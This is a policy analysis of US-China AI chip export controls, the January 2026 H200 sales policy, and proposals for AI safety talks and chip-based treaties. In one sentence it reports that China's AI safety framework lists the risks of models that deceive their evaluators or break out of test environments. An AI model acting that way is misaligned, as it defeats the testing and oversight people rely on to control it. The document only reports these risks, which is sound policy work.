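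How much the two governments need to trust each other depends on what they want to agree on. Limits on AI development would for now require a great deal of trust, because nobody can yet verify them well enough for each side to rely on inspections instead of the other's word. An incident hotline requires less, but each side must still believe that the other won't exploit what it learns. Both governments need this trust, and while selling chips might improve Beijing's opinion of Washington, it wouldn't convince Washington that Beijing keeps its promises.

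### What a trade of chips for a pact would involve

In Mallaby's version of a deal, the United States would loosen the chip controls if China insisted. Each government would review powerful models before release, roughly as the US Food and Drug Administration reviews medicines, and neither would allow companies to publish the weights of dangerous ones. He expects other countries to go along because none can build advanced AI without American or Chinese technology. The United States would have to accept these rules for its own companies, but Trump told other leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

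Singer, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks the United States should reject any exchange of chips for safety. He would limit talks to extreme risks, which he believes both countries now take seriously. As evidence he cites the Shanghai AI Lab's tests for such risks. An Anthropic co-founder found the results similar to his own company's. Chinese researchers did this work while the controls were in force, which suggests the controls haven't kept China from taking an interest in safety.

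If that interest is strong enough, Washington would be trading chips for something China would do anyway. Mallaby himself expects Beijing to restrict models that are good at hacking, because they would threaten order on the Chinese internet. But he fears that it might restrict them only at home and let companies publish them abroad. Trading chips would make most sense in return for a promise not to allow publication abroad. Outsiders could check such a promise fairly easily, since anyone can see whether a model is available to download. They would find it much harder to tell whether Chinese officials had tested a model honestly before its release.

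The two sides would then have to agree on who delivers first. The United States couldn't recall chips it had already shipped if China broke its promise. Having the chips would also make breaking it more attractive, because China would be better placed to compete without the agreement. McGuire raised this worry in his debate with Mallaby, asking how far anyone would trust China to keep its side once the United States had started to fall behind.

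If China moved first, its companies would stop publishing their best models and lose users to competitors, while Washington could still delay the licences or find a new reason to refuse them. China could resume publishing, but it wouldn't get the lost time back. American chip policy has changed often since 2025, so Chinese negotiators would have good reason to ask for delivery up front.

Dividing the deal into instalments would reduce the risk for both countries. The United States could license a limited number of chips every few months for as long as China kept its promise, so neither side would ever have given up much more than the other. This works only while China values the next shipment more than what it could gain by cheating. McGuire points out that stopping exports takes a few years to have its full effect. The threat of stopping them would also weaken as China's own chips improved.

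Washington could offer rented computing power instead. McGuire told Mallaby that if Chinese companies did all their work on American cloud services, the United States could in principle cut them off instantly. When Mallaby asked how it would know which accounts were Chinese, McGuire conceded that this was complicated. A formal agreement could require Chinese users to identify themselves. The November rule still lets Chinese companies rent capacity in US data centres. But access that Washington can end overnight is worth less to Beijing, particularly when it is trying to reduce its dependence on American technology.

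Triolo suggests a smaller first step: Washington could relax controls on some hardware for inference (running finished models) to build confidence. American officials might not consider this small. He writes that they stopped sales of the H20 because they saw inference as the last bottleneck they could still control, one that China would have to get past to build reasoning systems and AI agents.

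Beijing may also prefer to offer something other than limits on its AI in exchange for access to chips. Under the truce, it has already traded minerals for some American restraint on technology controls. Minerals suit a trade in instalments because the buyer can count each shipment and the seller can stop the next one. As long as Washington needs minerals badly enough to hold back on export controls, China has less reason to offer a safety pact for the same concession.

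## The case for selling older chips, and how much computing power is at stake

A third camp would sell China AI chips without waiting for a safety pact, as long as the chips are a generation or more behind the best. Its leading figures are Jensen Huang, President Trump and David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI. They expect Chinese developers who can buy Nvidia's chips to continue using them. Huawei would then lose customers, and Washington would keep some influence over Chinese AI.

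### Influence through dependence

In written remarks to Congress on 1 December 2026, Huang again argued that a ban on all sales would push China to build its own chip industry, and said that the United States could not "cede AI infrastructure leadership to China", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). He accepted that national security requires some limits. Sacks worries more about markets outside China. In a post quoted in AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025), he warned that China was exporting Huawei chips and DeepSeek models to the Global South. He thought the United States would lose much of that market unless it made American technology just as easy to buy.

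The argument depends on how hard it is to switch from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's. Programmers write software for Nvidia's chips with CUDA, the company's own platform, and a developer that moves to Huawei has to adapt that software to a less mature system. A company that buys from Nvidia also isn't paying Huawei or helping it find faults, so Huawei has less money and experience for its next chip. After the US government stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argued that such bans open markets to Chinese competitors and noted that this one had cost Nvidia $5.5 billion (ITIF, 2025).

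If Chinese companies depended on a steady supply of American chips, Washington could help deter China from breaking an agreement by threatening to stop the supply. Nvidia would lose little revenue if Washington carried out the threat. *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* (Mathur, 2026) reports that Nvidia's licensed sales of data centre chips to China came to $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026, out of data centre revenue of $107.6 billion.

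But Washington can cut off only future supplies, and a company that expected a cut-off could stockpile chips first. If the training compute of leading systems keeps doubling about every six months, a stockpile large enough for today's biggest training run will be a quarter of what a developer needs for the biggest run a year from now. A buyer without new supplies would fall behind fairly soon, although it could still run the models it had.

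Carrying out the threat to cut off chips also weakens China's dependence on them. Washington cut off chips in 2022, 2023 and April 2025, and each time it gave Chinese companies a reason to look for another supplier. Dependence alone hasn't produced restraint either. Developers trained 100 of 103 Chinese models from 2024 on American hardware, according to AI Frontiers, yet the Geneva talks in May of that year led to no commitments. But Washington wasn't offering chips in return for commitments, so the talks are a poor test of whether a threat tied to an agreement would work.

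Some critics doubt that sales create influence. Louis-Vincent Gave, who runs the financial firm Gavekal, compared the strategy to a drug dealer's, with Nvidia hooking China and then having power over it. Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that this wouldn't work because China is determined to develop its own chip industry "one way or another", and American chips would give it a big boost in the meantime.

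AI Frontiers adds that a chip ties its owner to the seller much less than a mobile network does. A country that buys Huawei's 5G equipment must also use Huawei's 5G software, but the owner of an Nvidia chip can train any model on it, including one that competes with American models. Sales might therefore give Washington influence over where Chinese companies buy hardware but not over what they build, which a safety agreement would have to limit.

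### The H200 policy of January 2026

On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, an older chip, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent of the proceeds. The H200 was then about 18 months behind Nvidia's best chip, according to The Guardian Nigeria.

The US government collects its share through an import tariff because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and the new rule sends the chips through a testing laboratory in the United States before they go on to China. A presidential proclamation of 14 January imposed a 25 percent tariff on the chips when they enter the United States. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), explains the mechanism.

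To get case-by-case review instead of a presumed refusal, an exporter has to satisfy BIS on several points:

- The chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and exchange less than 6,500 gigabytes a second with its memory. It must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out.
- China and Macau may receive at most half as much computing power, in any one chip model, as American customers have bought for use at home since that model went on sale.
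- The sale must not delay any American order or take factory capacity away from chips for American users.
- Nobody may use the chips for military, military-intelligence or weapons purposes. The Chinese buyer has to screen its own customers so that such users can't reach the chips over the internet, and the exporter has to give BIS a list of remote users from China, Russia and several other countries.
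- An independent laboratory, with its headquarters in the United States and no stake in the sale, must test a sample of the chips and confirm that they perform as the application says.

Chinese-owned data centres outside China still face a presumption of denial. McGuire argues in *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* that this keeps Chinese companies from using American chips to compete with American cloud providers abroad, but also means that every licensed chip ends up inside China.

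Most of the rule's conditions are hard to enforce. Laboratory testing can establish what a chip does, but not who will use it. McGuire writes that the Commerce Department has few ways to prove that an exporter's certificate is false, even for buyers with known military ties, such as Alibaba and Tencent. He concludes that the rule would block most sales if officials applied it faithfully and would protect very little if they applied it loosely. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is subtitled "Tough Guidelines, Weak Enforcement".

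CNAS explains how the ban on military use could fail. Once chips are in China, a buyer can pass them to someone else or rent them out over the internet. Chinese law requires companies to help the armed forces and security services, so Alibaba is unlikely to report a military customer to Washington. Buyers can also use front companies. Huawei probably used one called Sophgo to obtain chips from TSMC. CNAS gives the number as nearly three million, while AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) gives it as over two million.

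The promise about American supply is doubtful too. TSMC's chief executive had already said the company's advanced capacity was "about three times short" of demand, and SK Hynix, the largest maker of high-bandwidth memory, had sold out for 2026. CNAS also points out that the administration can change the rule or approve exports above the cap at any time.

Compliance with an AI treaty would be hard to verify, as it is with the ban on military use. Under the ban, the exporter vouches for how Chinese buyers will use a general-purpose product, and American officials can't check in person. Chips that report their location might reveal a diverted shipment, but they wouldn't identify a military user who rents them remotely.

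### What Beijing did with the offer

Beijing restricted the trade more tightly than Washington did. In January 2026 Chinese customs authorities reportedly told agents that H200s could not enter the country, while officials told technology companies not to buy them "unless necessary", CNAS reports. By July, however, officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training models, probably fewer than 200,000 in total, but should favour Chinese chips for running them. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* attributes these details to the technology publication The Information.

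By November several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, and about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's permission. Nvidia had taken a $400 million charge for excess H200 stock in the first half of the year, according to The Korea Times. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said it had stopped shipping licensed chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, and had no current plans to ship more. She gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Huang had resigned the week before and returned on 23 November. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) notes that the $2.4 billion of sales in the preceding quarter covers all licensed Hopper products, so H200 sales alone may have been smaller.

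Chinese companies wanted the chips. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than six million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than three million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that needs no special permission from Washington, worth over $35 billion at list prices.

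So the reluctance came from the government. CNAS suggests that Beijing's vague restrictions preserved its leverage before a summit with Trump, kept up demand for Huawei's chips, and left it free to end imports once Chinese chips were good enough. Roy (2026) reports in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* that Sacks himself said China was "rejecting" the H200. This is a serious problem for the dependence argument, because the companies that might become dependent don't decide how much they import, and the government that does decide regards dependence as a danger. Beijing was already keeping out the chips that Nvidia stopped shipping in November.

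Trump has nevertheless suggested selling China the next generation, Blackwell, as well. He told Fox News in Shenzhen in November 2026 that "in two years or three years" he would say "go ahead. You can now sell Blackwells", because Nvidia would by then have something better. He called the H200s "semi-obsolete". His term ends in January 2029, so the decision could fall to another president. Congress may also intervene. The AI Overwatch Act, a bill to keep Blackwells from China, has reached the final negotiations over the annual defence package, according to The Straits Times' *Trump suggests US can sell Blackwell chips to China in future*.

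Selling each generation of chips when the next one replaces it would keep Chinese companies a few years behind in hardware, but it would also let Beijing wait for Blackwells without conceding anything.

### Measuring the stakes

The effect of chip sales on the balance of computing power depends mostly on how many chips are sold. The highest estimate, made by the Institute for Progress in December 2025, assumes that nobody limits the trade. *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China* (Phillips-Robins, 2025) reports the institute's estimate that China would buy more than two million chips over the following year. The ratio of American to Chinese installed compute would fall from more than 10 to between 1.2 and 5.

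McGuire used an estimate that Nvidia had sold around two million H200s in the United States, so the cap in the January rule would let China buy about one million. He calculated that those chips would increase the compute China installs in 2026 by 250 percent, compared with relying on Chinese chips alone. This implies that Chinese factories would supply the equivalent of about 400,000 H200s that year. The percentage increase in China's total stock of compute would be smaller. If Washington applied the same formula to Blackwells, McGuire thinks it could permit the sale of 2.5 million of them in 2027 and increase the compute China installs that year by more than 1,000 percent.

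CNAS reached similar numbers in January 2026 by a slightly different method. It assumed that Nvidia had sold two million H200s worldwide and that 85 percent had gone to American users. Including AMD's comparable chip, it estimated the cap at about 890,000 H200-equivalents, compared with Chinese production of 390,000. If Washington licensed every model eligible under the rule, including the H100, the total could reach 2.3 million.

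The estimate of Chinese production is the least reliable number in these calculations. CNAS averaged two forecasts for 2026. SemiAnalysis expected a shortage of high-bandwidth memory to limit output to 300,000 of Huawei's 910C chips, while Bloomberg forecast 600,000 910Cs plus 100,000 of a newer model. Estimates for 2025 differ even more. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that Huawei would make 200,000 AI chips, while AI Frontiers gives a figure of 805,000. If China could make the equivalent of 800,000 H200s in a year, importing a million H200s would add 125 percent to domestic production instead of 250 percent.

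On any of these figures, China produces far less computing power than the United States and its suppliers. In May 2026 Anthropic cited an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's product plans, which found that Huawei would produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Huawei's output can rise and still shrink relative to Nvidia's, because Nvidia's is growing faster. Phillips-Robins cites public estimates that American companies would outproduce Chinese ones by at least 20 to 1 in 2025 and 50 to 1 in 2026, adjusted for performance.

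TrendForce forecasts that Chinese suppliers will have nearly 80 percent of the market in 2026, but they can win that much of a restricted market and still supply far less computing power than their customers want.

Chinese companies have also obtained American computing power without a licence to import chips, by renting data centres abroad. Before the November 2026 rule on remote access, the Institute for Progress forecast that such rentals would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, and smuggling 7 percent, according to The Business Times. The actual share from rentals now depends on how well BIS enforces the rule.

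Nobody can measure smuggling directly, but the evidence that it happens is strong. AI Frontiers cites reports that tens to hundreds of thousands of chips were smuggled into China in 2024. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*, in The Indian Express, describes a recent study that found numerical traces in leading Chinese open-weight models, which suggest their developers trained them on banned Blackwell chips. Huang, who has an interest in playing the problem down, told senators on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

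### A worked example

Suppose that in one year the United States adds computing power equal to four million H200s, and China adds the equivalent of 400,000 from its own factories. The Chinese figure is close to the estimates by McGuire and CNAS. The American figure is hypothetical, chosen to give a starting ratio of ten to one. Licensed sales would change the ratio as follows.

| H200s delivered to China | Compute China adds (in H200s) | US additions compared with China's |
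| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 400,000 | 10 to 1 |
| 200,000 | 600,000 | 6.7 to 1 |
| 1 million | 1.4 million | 2.9 to 1 |
| 2 million | 2.4 million | 1.7 to 1 |

Selling one million chips to China divides the ratio by 3.5 whatever the American number is, but the remaining lead depends on that number. If the United States added 20 million H200-equivalents, 50 times China's own production, it would still be ahead by about 14 to 1 after the sale. If Nvidia made the million chips for China at the expense of American customers, the original American figure of four million would fall to three million and the ratio would be only 2.1 to 1.

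Installed totals change more slowly because both countries already own many chips. If the United States had ten million H200-equivalents in its data centres and China had one million, another million for China would cut the ratio from 10:1 to 5:1. The example leaves out rented and smuggled chips, which raise China's starting point and make a given sale matter less. Phillips-Robins expects that if licensed sales stayed in the low hundreds of thousands, many of the chips would replace ones that Chinese developers would otherwise have smuggled or rented.

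Beijing's reported limit of fewer than 200,000 chips corresponds at most to the second row of the table. The H200 policy has therefore reduced the US lead by much less than McGuire and CNAS feared in January 2026. This is mostly because of Beijing's limit, since Washington's own cap would have allowed something close to the third row. CNAS notes that if American compute keeps growing near its past rate of threefold a year while exports to China stay fixed, the lead will widen again. Selling a fixed number of old chips is therefore a limited concession, unlike granting China a right to half of each new generation.

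Phillips-Robins would have used the licences for bargaining, much like the instalments in a trade of chips for a safety pact. The Commerce Department can set how many chips a licence covers and when it expires, and can revoke it at any time. It could hold back each batch until Beijing made progress on rare earth shipments or trade cooperation. The administration did something similar in the Middle East, where Trump announced deals for millions of chips in May 2025 and officials approved only 35,000 for Saudi and Emirati companies six months later. In China's case, however, Beijing held back deliveries.

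### Whether refusal speeds self-reliance

Huang and Sacks think export bans help Chinese chipmakers by removing their strongest competitor, and some evidence supports this. ITIF (2025) argued in December that Beijing would rather have its companies buy domestic chips, even inferior ones, and that the American ban therefore "had been achieving exactly what China wanted". When BIS released the November 2026 rule, shares in SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, rose by as much as 9 percent while those of Chinese AI developers fell. According to The Korea Times, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said that the 2022 controls may have surprised Beijing, but that China had since made real progress on a domestic supply chain.

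However, China set out to make its own chips long before Washington restricted chip exports. Anthropic notes that Beijing launched the Made in China 2025 programme and a national semiconductor investment fund years before the controls. It also quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who dismissed the idea that importing American chips would slow China's drive for self-sufficiency. Yang (2025), writing for the advocacy group Citizen Power Initiatives for China, argues that the direction of Chinese policy no longer depends on whether Washington tightens or loosens its rules, and Beijing's response to the H200 supports that view.

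The early start of these programmes shows that the controls didn't create China's policy of self-reliance, but they could still have accelerated it. Before 2022 a Chinese company could support the policy in principle and keep buying from Nvidia because the chips were better. After the controls it had a commercial reason to help Huawei improve. The H200 episode provides little evidence about whether uninterrupted sales would have preserved China's dependence, because the offer came after three years of restrictions and reversals. *U.S. chip policy on China* (Moretti, 2026), published in the state-run Beijing Review, called the American approach "flawed and unstable". The episode does suggest that sales can't easily restore dependence once Washington has shown that it will cut off supplies.

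Export controls on chips increase demand for Chinese-made ones, but controls on chipmaking machines limit how many chips Chinese factories can make. Most of the evidence that controls have slowed Chinese chipmaking concerns those on machines. AI Frontiers estimates that if American pressure hadn't stopped ASML from delivering an extreme ultraviolet machine to SMIC in 2019, SMIC would probably have bought many more and become the world's second-largest producer of advanced AI chips, after TSMC.

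A government could therefore sell chips to China but withhold the machines for making them, which would take customers from Huawei while limiting its production. Phillips-Robins thinks the sales strategy would work best this way. But it requires the Dutch and Japanese governments to stop their own companies from selling the machines, and they may ask why those companies should lose sales while Nvidia sells to China.

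Sacks's worry about the Global South also looks premature. As of July 2025, AI Frontiers had identified only one announced project to install Huawei's AI chips abroad, a plan for 3,000 chips in Malaysia that the government there later retracted. Selling American chips to China might even help Huawei in those markets. McGuire and Anthropic both argue that if Chinese companies had enough Nvidia chips at home, they could send more Chinese chips abroad.

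Huawei won't have a chip as powerful as the H200 until late 2027, according to its published schedule. An offer of H200s should lose much of its appeal once Huawei can make enough comparable chips, which will probably take longer than designing them.

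## The case for keeping chip policy out of safety talks

The United States and China could also discuss AI safety without discussing chips. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes regular meetings at which technical specialists from both governments would compare what they know about dangerous AI models and ways to make them safer. Neither government would offer anything in return for what the other did. Any talks about export controls would take place elsewhere.

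The Brookings Institution published that proposal in July 2026, and the Carnegie Endowment published a similar one the same month. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls his version "AI safety in parallel". Each country would take the precautions it considers essential to its own security, whatever the other did, and the talks would help both improve theirs. Sheehan thinks the United States should leave the talks if Chinese officials come only to bargain for chips.

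People who disagree about chip sales can agree to keep chip policy out of safety talks. McGuire wants much tighter controls, and he too would keep them out of the talks. In September 2026, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said chip controls were not on the agenda of the AI talks, according to The Jakarta Post's *Bessent proposes US-China AI safety notifications in talks with Chinese vice premier* (2026).

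### Precautions that need no exchange

A government that tests whether AI models can help build a biological weapon protects its own people, even if its rival tests nothing. If that protection is worth more than the tests cost, the government has reason to run them without being offered chips. Offering chips could even delay testing, because Beijing would have a reason to wait for them before running tests it had planned anyway.

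Sheehan adds that safety work done as a concession would be done badly. Customs officers can apply a tariff cut without believing in it, but making AI systems safe takes sustained effort by people who want to solve the problem, because the systems keep changing.

China has taken some precautions without a deal. Its AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 lists the risks of models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments, according to The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. The framework also recommends that developers check safety during training, but it is guidance rather than law.

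Both governments have also moved to restrict their strongest models. In June 2026 Washington ordered Anthropic to limit foreign access to two of its models, and it still reserves the more capable one for approved American users. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* reports that China is moving towards a rule that would keep its most capable models closed and available only to approved users. Each government fears that the other could use its models to attack its networks. If Beijing adopts the rule to protect itself, Washington will get much of what Sebastian Mallaby would trade chips for without giving up any chips.

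Supporters of separate tracks also want to protect safety talks from trade disputes. When one negotiation covers both subjects, either government can refuse to discuss accidents until it gets its way on chips. Taking chips off the agenda removes that bargain, but it protects the talks only partly, because Beijing could still cancel a meeting over a new export rule. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), of Tsinghua University's security studies centre, considers the main obstacles to cooperation political rather than technical. Xiao suggests that governments avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. If the talks broke down, each country would still have its own tests and rules, and would lose only what it was learning from the other.

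Separation also restricts what Washington can ask for in safety talks. MacCarthy and Schonander say it should not use the talks to limit what Chinese models can do, because that is the job of export controls. They would therefore not press China to give up open-weight models, though they would discuss how to make such models more secure. They would also leave out Chinese access to the best American models, which they consider politically impossible in Washington. These exclusions make the talks easier to hold, but they also take off the agenda some of the decisions that most affect the other country's safety.

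### What Biden and Xi agreed in 2024

MacCarthy and Schonander's model is the statement on nuclear weapons that President Biden and Xi Jinping made in Lima on 16 November 2024. Both leaders endorsed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". These words appear in both the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) and the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024). Both accounts also include a sentence about developing military AI prudently, which commits neither country to anything specific.

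The nuclear sentence covers only the decision to use the weapons. It doesn't define human control or explicitly limit AI that warns of an attack or recommends a response. Some later descriptions go further. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, write that the two leaders also agreed to avoid integrating AI into nuclear command and control systems. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, writes that they signed an agreement. Neither official account mentions such a ban or a signed document.

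According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the governments negotiated the timing and context of the Lima announcement, but not whether to follow the policy. Each had its own reasons for keeping people in control of the weapons, and neither made its restraint depend on the other's. Biden, for example, gave up nothing there, because the United States had already promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a "human in the loop" for all actions critical to the president's nuclear decisions, as Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* notes.

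China's position is harder to establish. The United States sought a similar understanding before Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, in November 2023, but did not get it. In September 2024 about 60 countries adopted a non-binding pledge in Seoul to keep nuclear weapons under human control, but China did not sign, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment*. Two months later Xi affirmed the principle of human control. When reporters asked whether China's position had changed, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, replied, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today," according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024).

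China may always have intended to keep humans in control and objected only to saying so at the United States' request. Lawfare suggests that Chinese officials may have valued the proposal less because it came from a rival and asked nothing new of the United States. Other states were also cautious, and in 2023 the United States removed a similar clause from its own declaration on military AI so that more of them would endorse the rest. Still, the claim that China would have kept human control anyway is inferred from its interests, whereas the United States had committed to it in writing two years earlier.

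In Lima, Xi also complained about the chip controls, and Biden defended them. The Chinese ministry lists the sentence on AI and nuclear weapons among the "common understandings" and Xi's complaint among the differences, and neither government's account connects the two. So a dispute over chips didn't prevent a shared statement on AI. But the statement was easy to make, since Sullivan saw no imminent risk that anyone would hand control of nuclear weapons to AI.

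### Subjects that give little away

A government that shares its safety methods may also strengthen its rival. For this reason, RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) separates technical subjects from non-technical ones, and it gives three examples of how technical work on safety can add to capability:

- Developers can train a model on people's ratings of its answers to make it behave better. The same method can train it to follow Communist Party ideology.
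- A test that measures how well a model can hack can also help train it to hack.
- Research into how models work internally has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs.

More efficient designs let a developer do more with the chips it has, so the United States could weaken its own export controls by sharing safety research that reveals such designs.

Safety measures can also encourage risk-taking. American officials decided against giving Pakistan locks for its nuclear weapons partly because they feared that better control over launches would lead Pakistan to keep the weapons at higher readiness. RAND sees a similar danger that China could put safer but still unreliable AI into military systems. Chinese researchers will probably discover most of the same safety methods in time, but RAND thinks even a few months' lead could matter.

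It therefore considers non-technical subjects the safer choice. Officials could compare how they manage risks, which capabilities they treat as red lines and how they run a safety institute. The United States might learn from the comparison, since RAND found that all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting, which American officials were still debating.

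Bucknall and colleagues ask, for each technical area, whether cooperation could make AI more capable in general, help the rival in particular, expose secrets or give a partner the chance to do harm. They judge research on verification and shared protocols easier to cooperate on than infrastructure and evaluations.

| Area | What cooperation could give away | How to reduce the risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
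| Verification: checking claims about models or data centres | Details of hardware and its security; a chance to plant a flaw that lets a partner fake compliance | Agree which claims to check; develop the tools in the open |
| Protocols: shared safety procedures and definitions of incidents | Little, though a state may push standards that favour its own companies | Write down only what both sides already know |
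| Infrastructure: shared software or computing power | Resources that also help to build stronger models | Share software for running tests |
| Evaluations: tests of what models can do | Ways to draw out a model's best performance; secrets about weapons or networks | Test for less sensitive faults, such as false or biased answers |

Supporters of separate tracks most want to discuss evaluations, even though these are among the harder areas. Singer would begin with tests for extreme risks, but neither side would share specialised knowledge in fields such as biology or explain how it prompts models to disclose sensitive data. Sheehan would weigh the gain in safety against the gain in capability. He would probably want even an adversary to adopt a technique that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. His test is sensible but hard to apply, because nobody can measure those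 percentages reliably in advance. Where a direct exchange looks too risky, he would have officials discuss only their general approach to testing.

Some shared infrastructure would bring chip policy back into the talks. Bucknall and colleagues, for example, discuss an international computing cluster for safety research. If Chinese researchers joined, the US government would have to decide whether to let them use chips that it won't sell to China.

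An incident hotline is easier to keep separate from chip policy, because a country can benefit from sending a warning as well as from receiving one. Xiao points out that a government could mistake an AI accident for a deliberate attack and retaliate. A country whose system had gone wrong would want to explain the accident quickly. It would have much less reason to report an embarrassing failure that stayed inside its own borders, and might do so only if the other side did the same.

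### Limits that pay only if both sides accept them

Some precautions hurt a country more than they help it unless its rival takes them too. Suppose a country loses 10 points of advantage by slowing AI development, but gains 4 points of safety from its own slowdown and 8 from its rival's. A country that slows down alone loses 6 points overall, so neither will do it. If both slow down, each gains 2. But each would gain 8 if only its rival slowed down, so both need a way to check that the other is keeping its promise. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why parallel action can produce safety tests and still fail to produce a slowdown.

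US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade* reports that China's foreign ministry has dismissed American technology leaders' calls to pace AI development as "fear-mongering".

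Computing power also determines how much each country would give up. Suppose the United States and China agreed to ban training runs of more than 10^27 operations. If Chinese companies had only enough chips for runs half that size, the ban would at first restrict only American companies. If Washington then sold China enough chips for runs of ten times the limit, the ban would restrict Chinese companies too. Negotiators couldn't leave chip sales to separate talks, because each large sale would change how much each country gave up under the ban.

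McGuire rejects the nuclear statement as a template for agreements that would constrain China's AI development. He thinks nuclear weapons are probably "a class of one" even among military uses, because he sees no other capability for which both countries would willingly give up the advantages of AI. Werbach similarly doubts that either country would give up AI that finds unknown software flaws for cyberattacks or helps recruit spies.

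Supporters of separate tracks largely accept this limit. Sheehan calls binding agreements a bonus rather than the immediate goal. He concedes that parallel action may not be enough, depending on how the technology develops, and says the two countries would then have to adapt quickly. MacCarthy and Schonander would postpone red lines and restrictions on releasing models until the governments had rebuilt some trust. For now, they don't think the talks should even aim for shared norms. McGuire expects pressure from outside the talks to make Beijing more willing to accept tougher terms.

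RAND's account of cooperation on nuclear locks supports starting with modest talks. American and Soviet specialists had a history of contact when their governments cooperated on the locks, and the lack of such contact hindered cooperation with China and Pakistan. Research on verification could prepare for limits more directly, since specialists could work out how to measure a training run before either government agreed to restrict one.

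The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, thinks the United States and China should act before they trust each other. It urged American officials to ask China directly whether it would consider ways to pace AI development, and not to let complaints about chips or distillation take up the meeting. It also wants both countries to publish their research on alignment and on controlling AI models. It sees a case for the United States to publish some of this even if China doesn't, because safer Chinese models would reduce the danger to everyone. Such publishing is parallel action, but Bessent's remark suggests that Washington would slow development only if China did.

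Adapting as quickly as Sheehan recommends would be difficult. To limit training, the two governments would have to agree on a cap, a system of inspections and a policy on chip sales. Officials who had kept chips off the agenda might have made progress on inspections, but they would have to start from scratch on chip sales.

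## The case for making chips the subject of an agreement

Negotiators who want to cap AI training can't ignore chip sales, so some researchers would start with an agreement on chips. Under such a treaty, a country could buy and keep large numbers of AI chips only if it let others check how it used them. A country that broke the agreed limits would lose access to chips. The treaty would require reliable ways to count chips and monitor their use, and sales to China can make both easier or harder.

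### Two draft treaties

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that borrows a rule from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members of that treaty may not export nuclear material to countries that don't accept inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A similar new agency for AI would write safety and security standards for the largest training runs and check that governments enforce them. Only countries that met the standards could import the best chips in bulk.

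Only a handful of governments would have to withhold chips, because the key suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield thinks the threat of withholding them would work because chips go out of date so quickly that no country could rely on a stockpile for long. The rule would hardly affect ordinary trade, since fewer than one chip in 400,000 is an advanced AI chip.

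Belfield wrote the proposal in September 2024, when American rules kept all advanced AI chips from China, and argued that it would at least give Beijing a way to regain access. But he thought the agency would probably begin with American allies only, because Chinese anger about the chip controls, American fear of espionage and the general hostility between the two countries would keep China out. Without China, the agreement would be an allied export control with a procedure for joining, and it wouldn't limit what the United States and China do to each other.

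*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would put the United States and China in charge from the start. It would stop developers from building AI smarter than humans at every mental task until they know how to do so safely. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes such AI could cause human extinction.

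The draft bans training runs of more than 10^24 operations. That limit is a tenth of the European Union's threshold and less than the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must keep the chips in a data centre that the government has declared to the other members. By comparison, the American rule of November 2026 lets a foreign data centre give restricted companies access to about 750 H100s without a licence.

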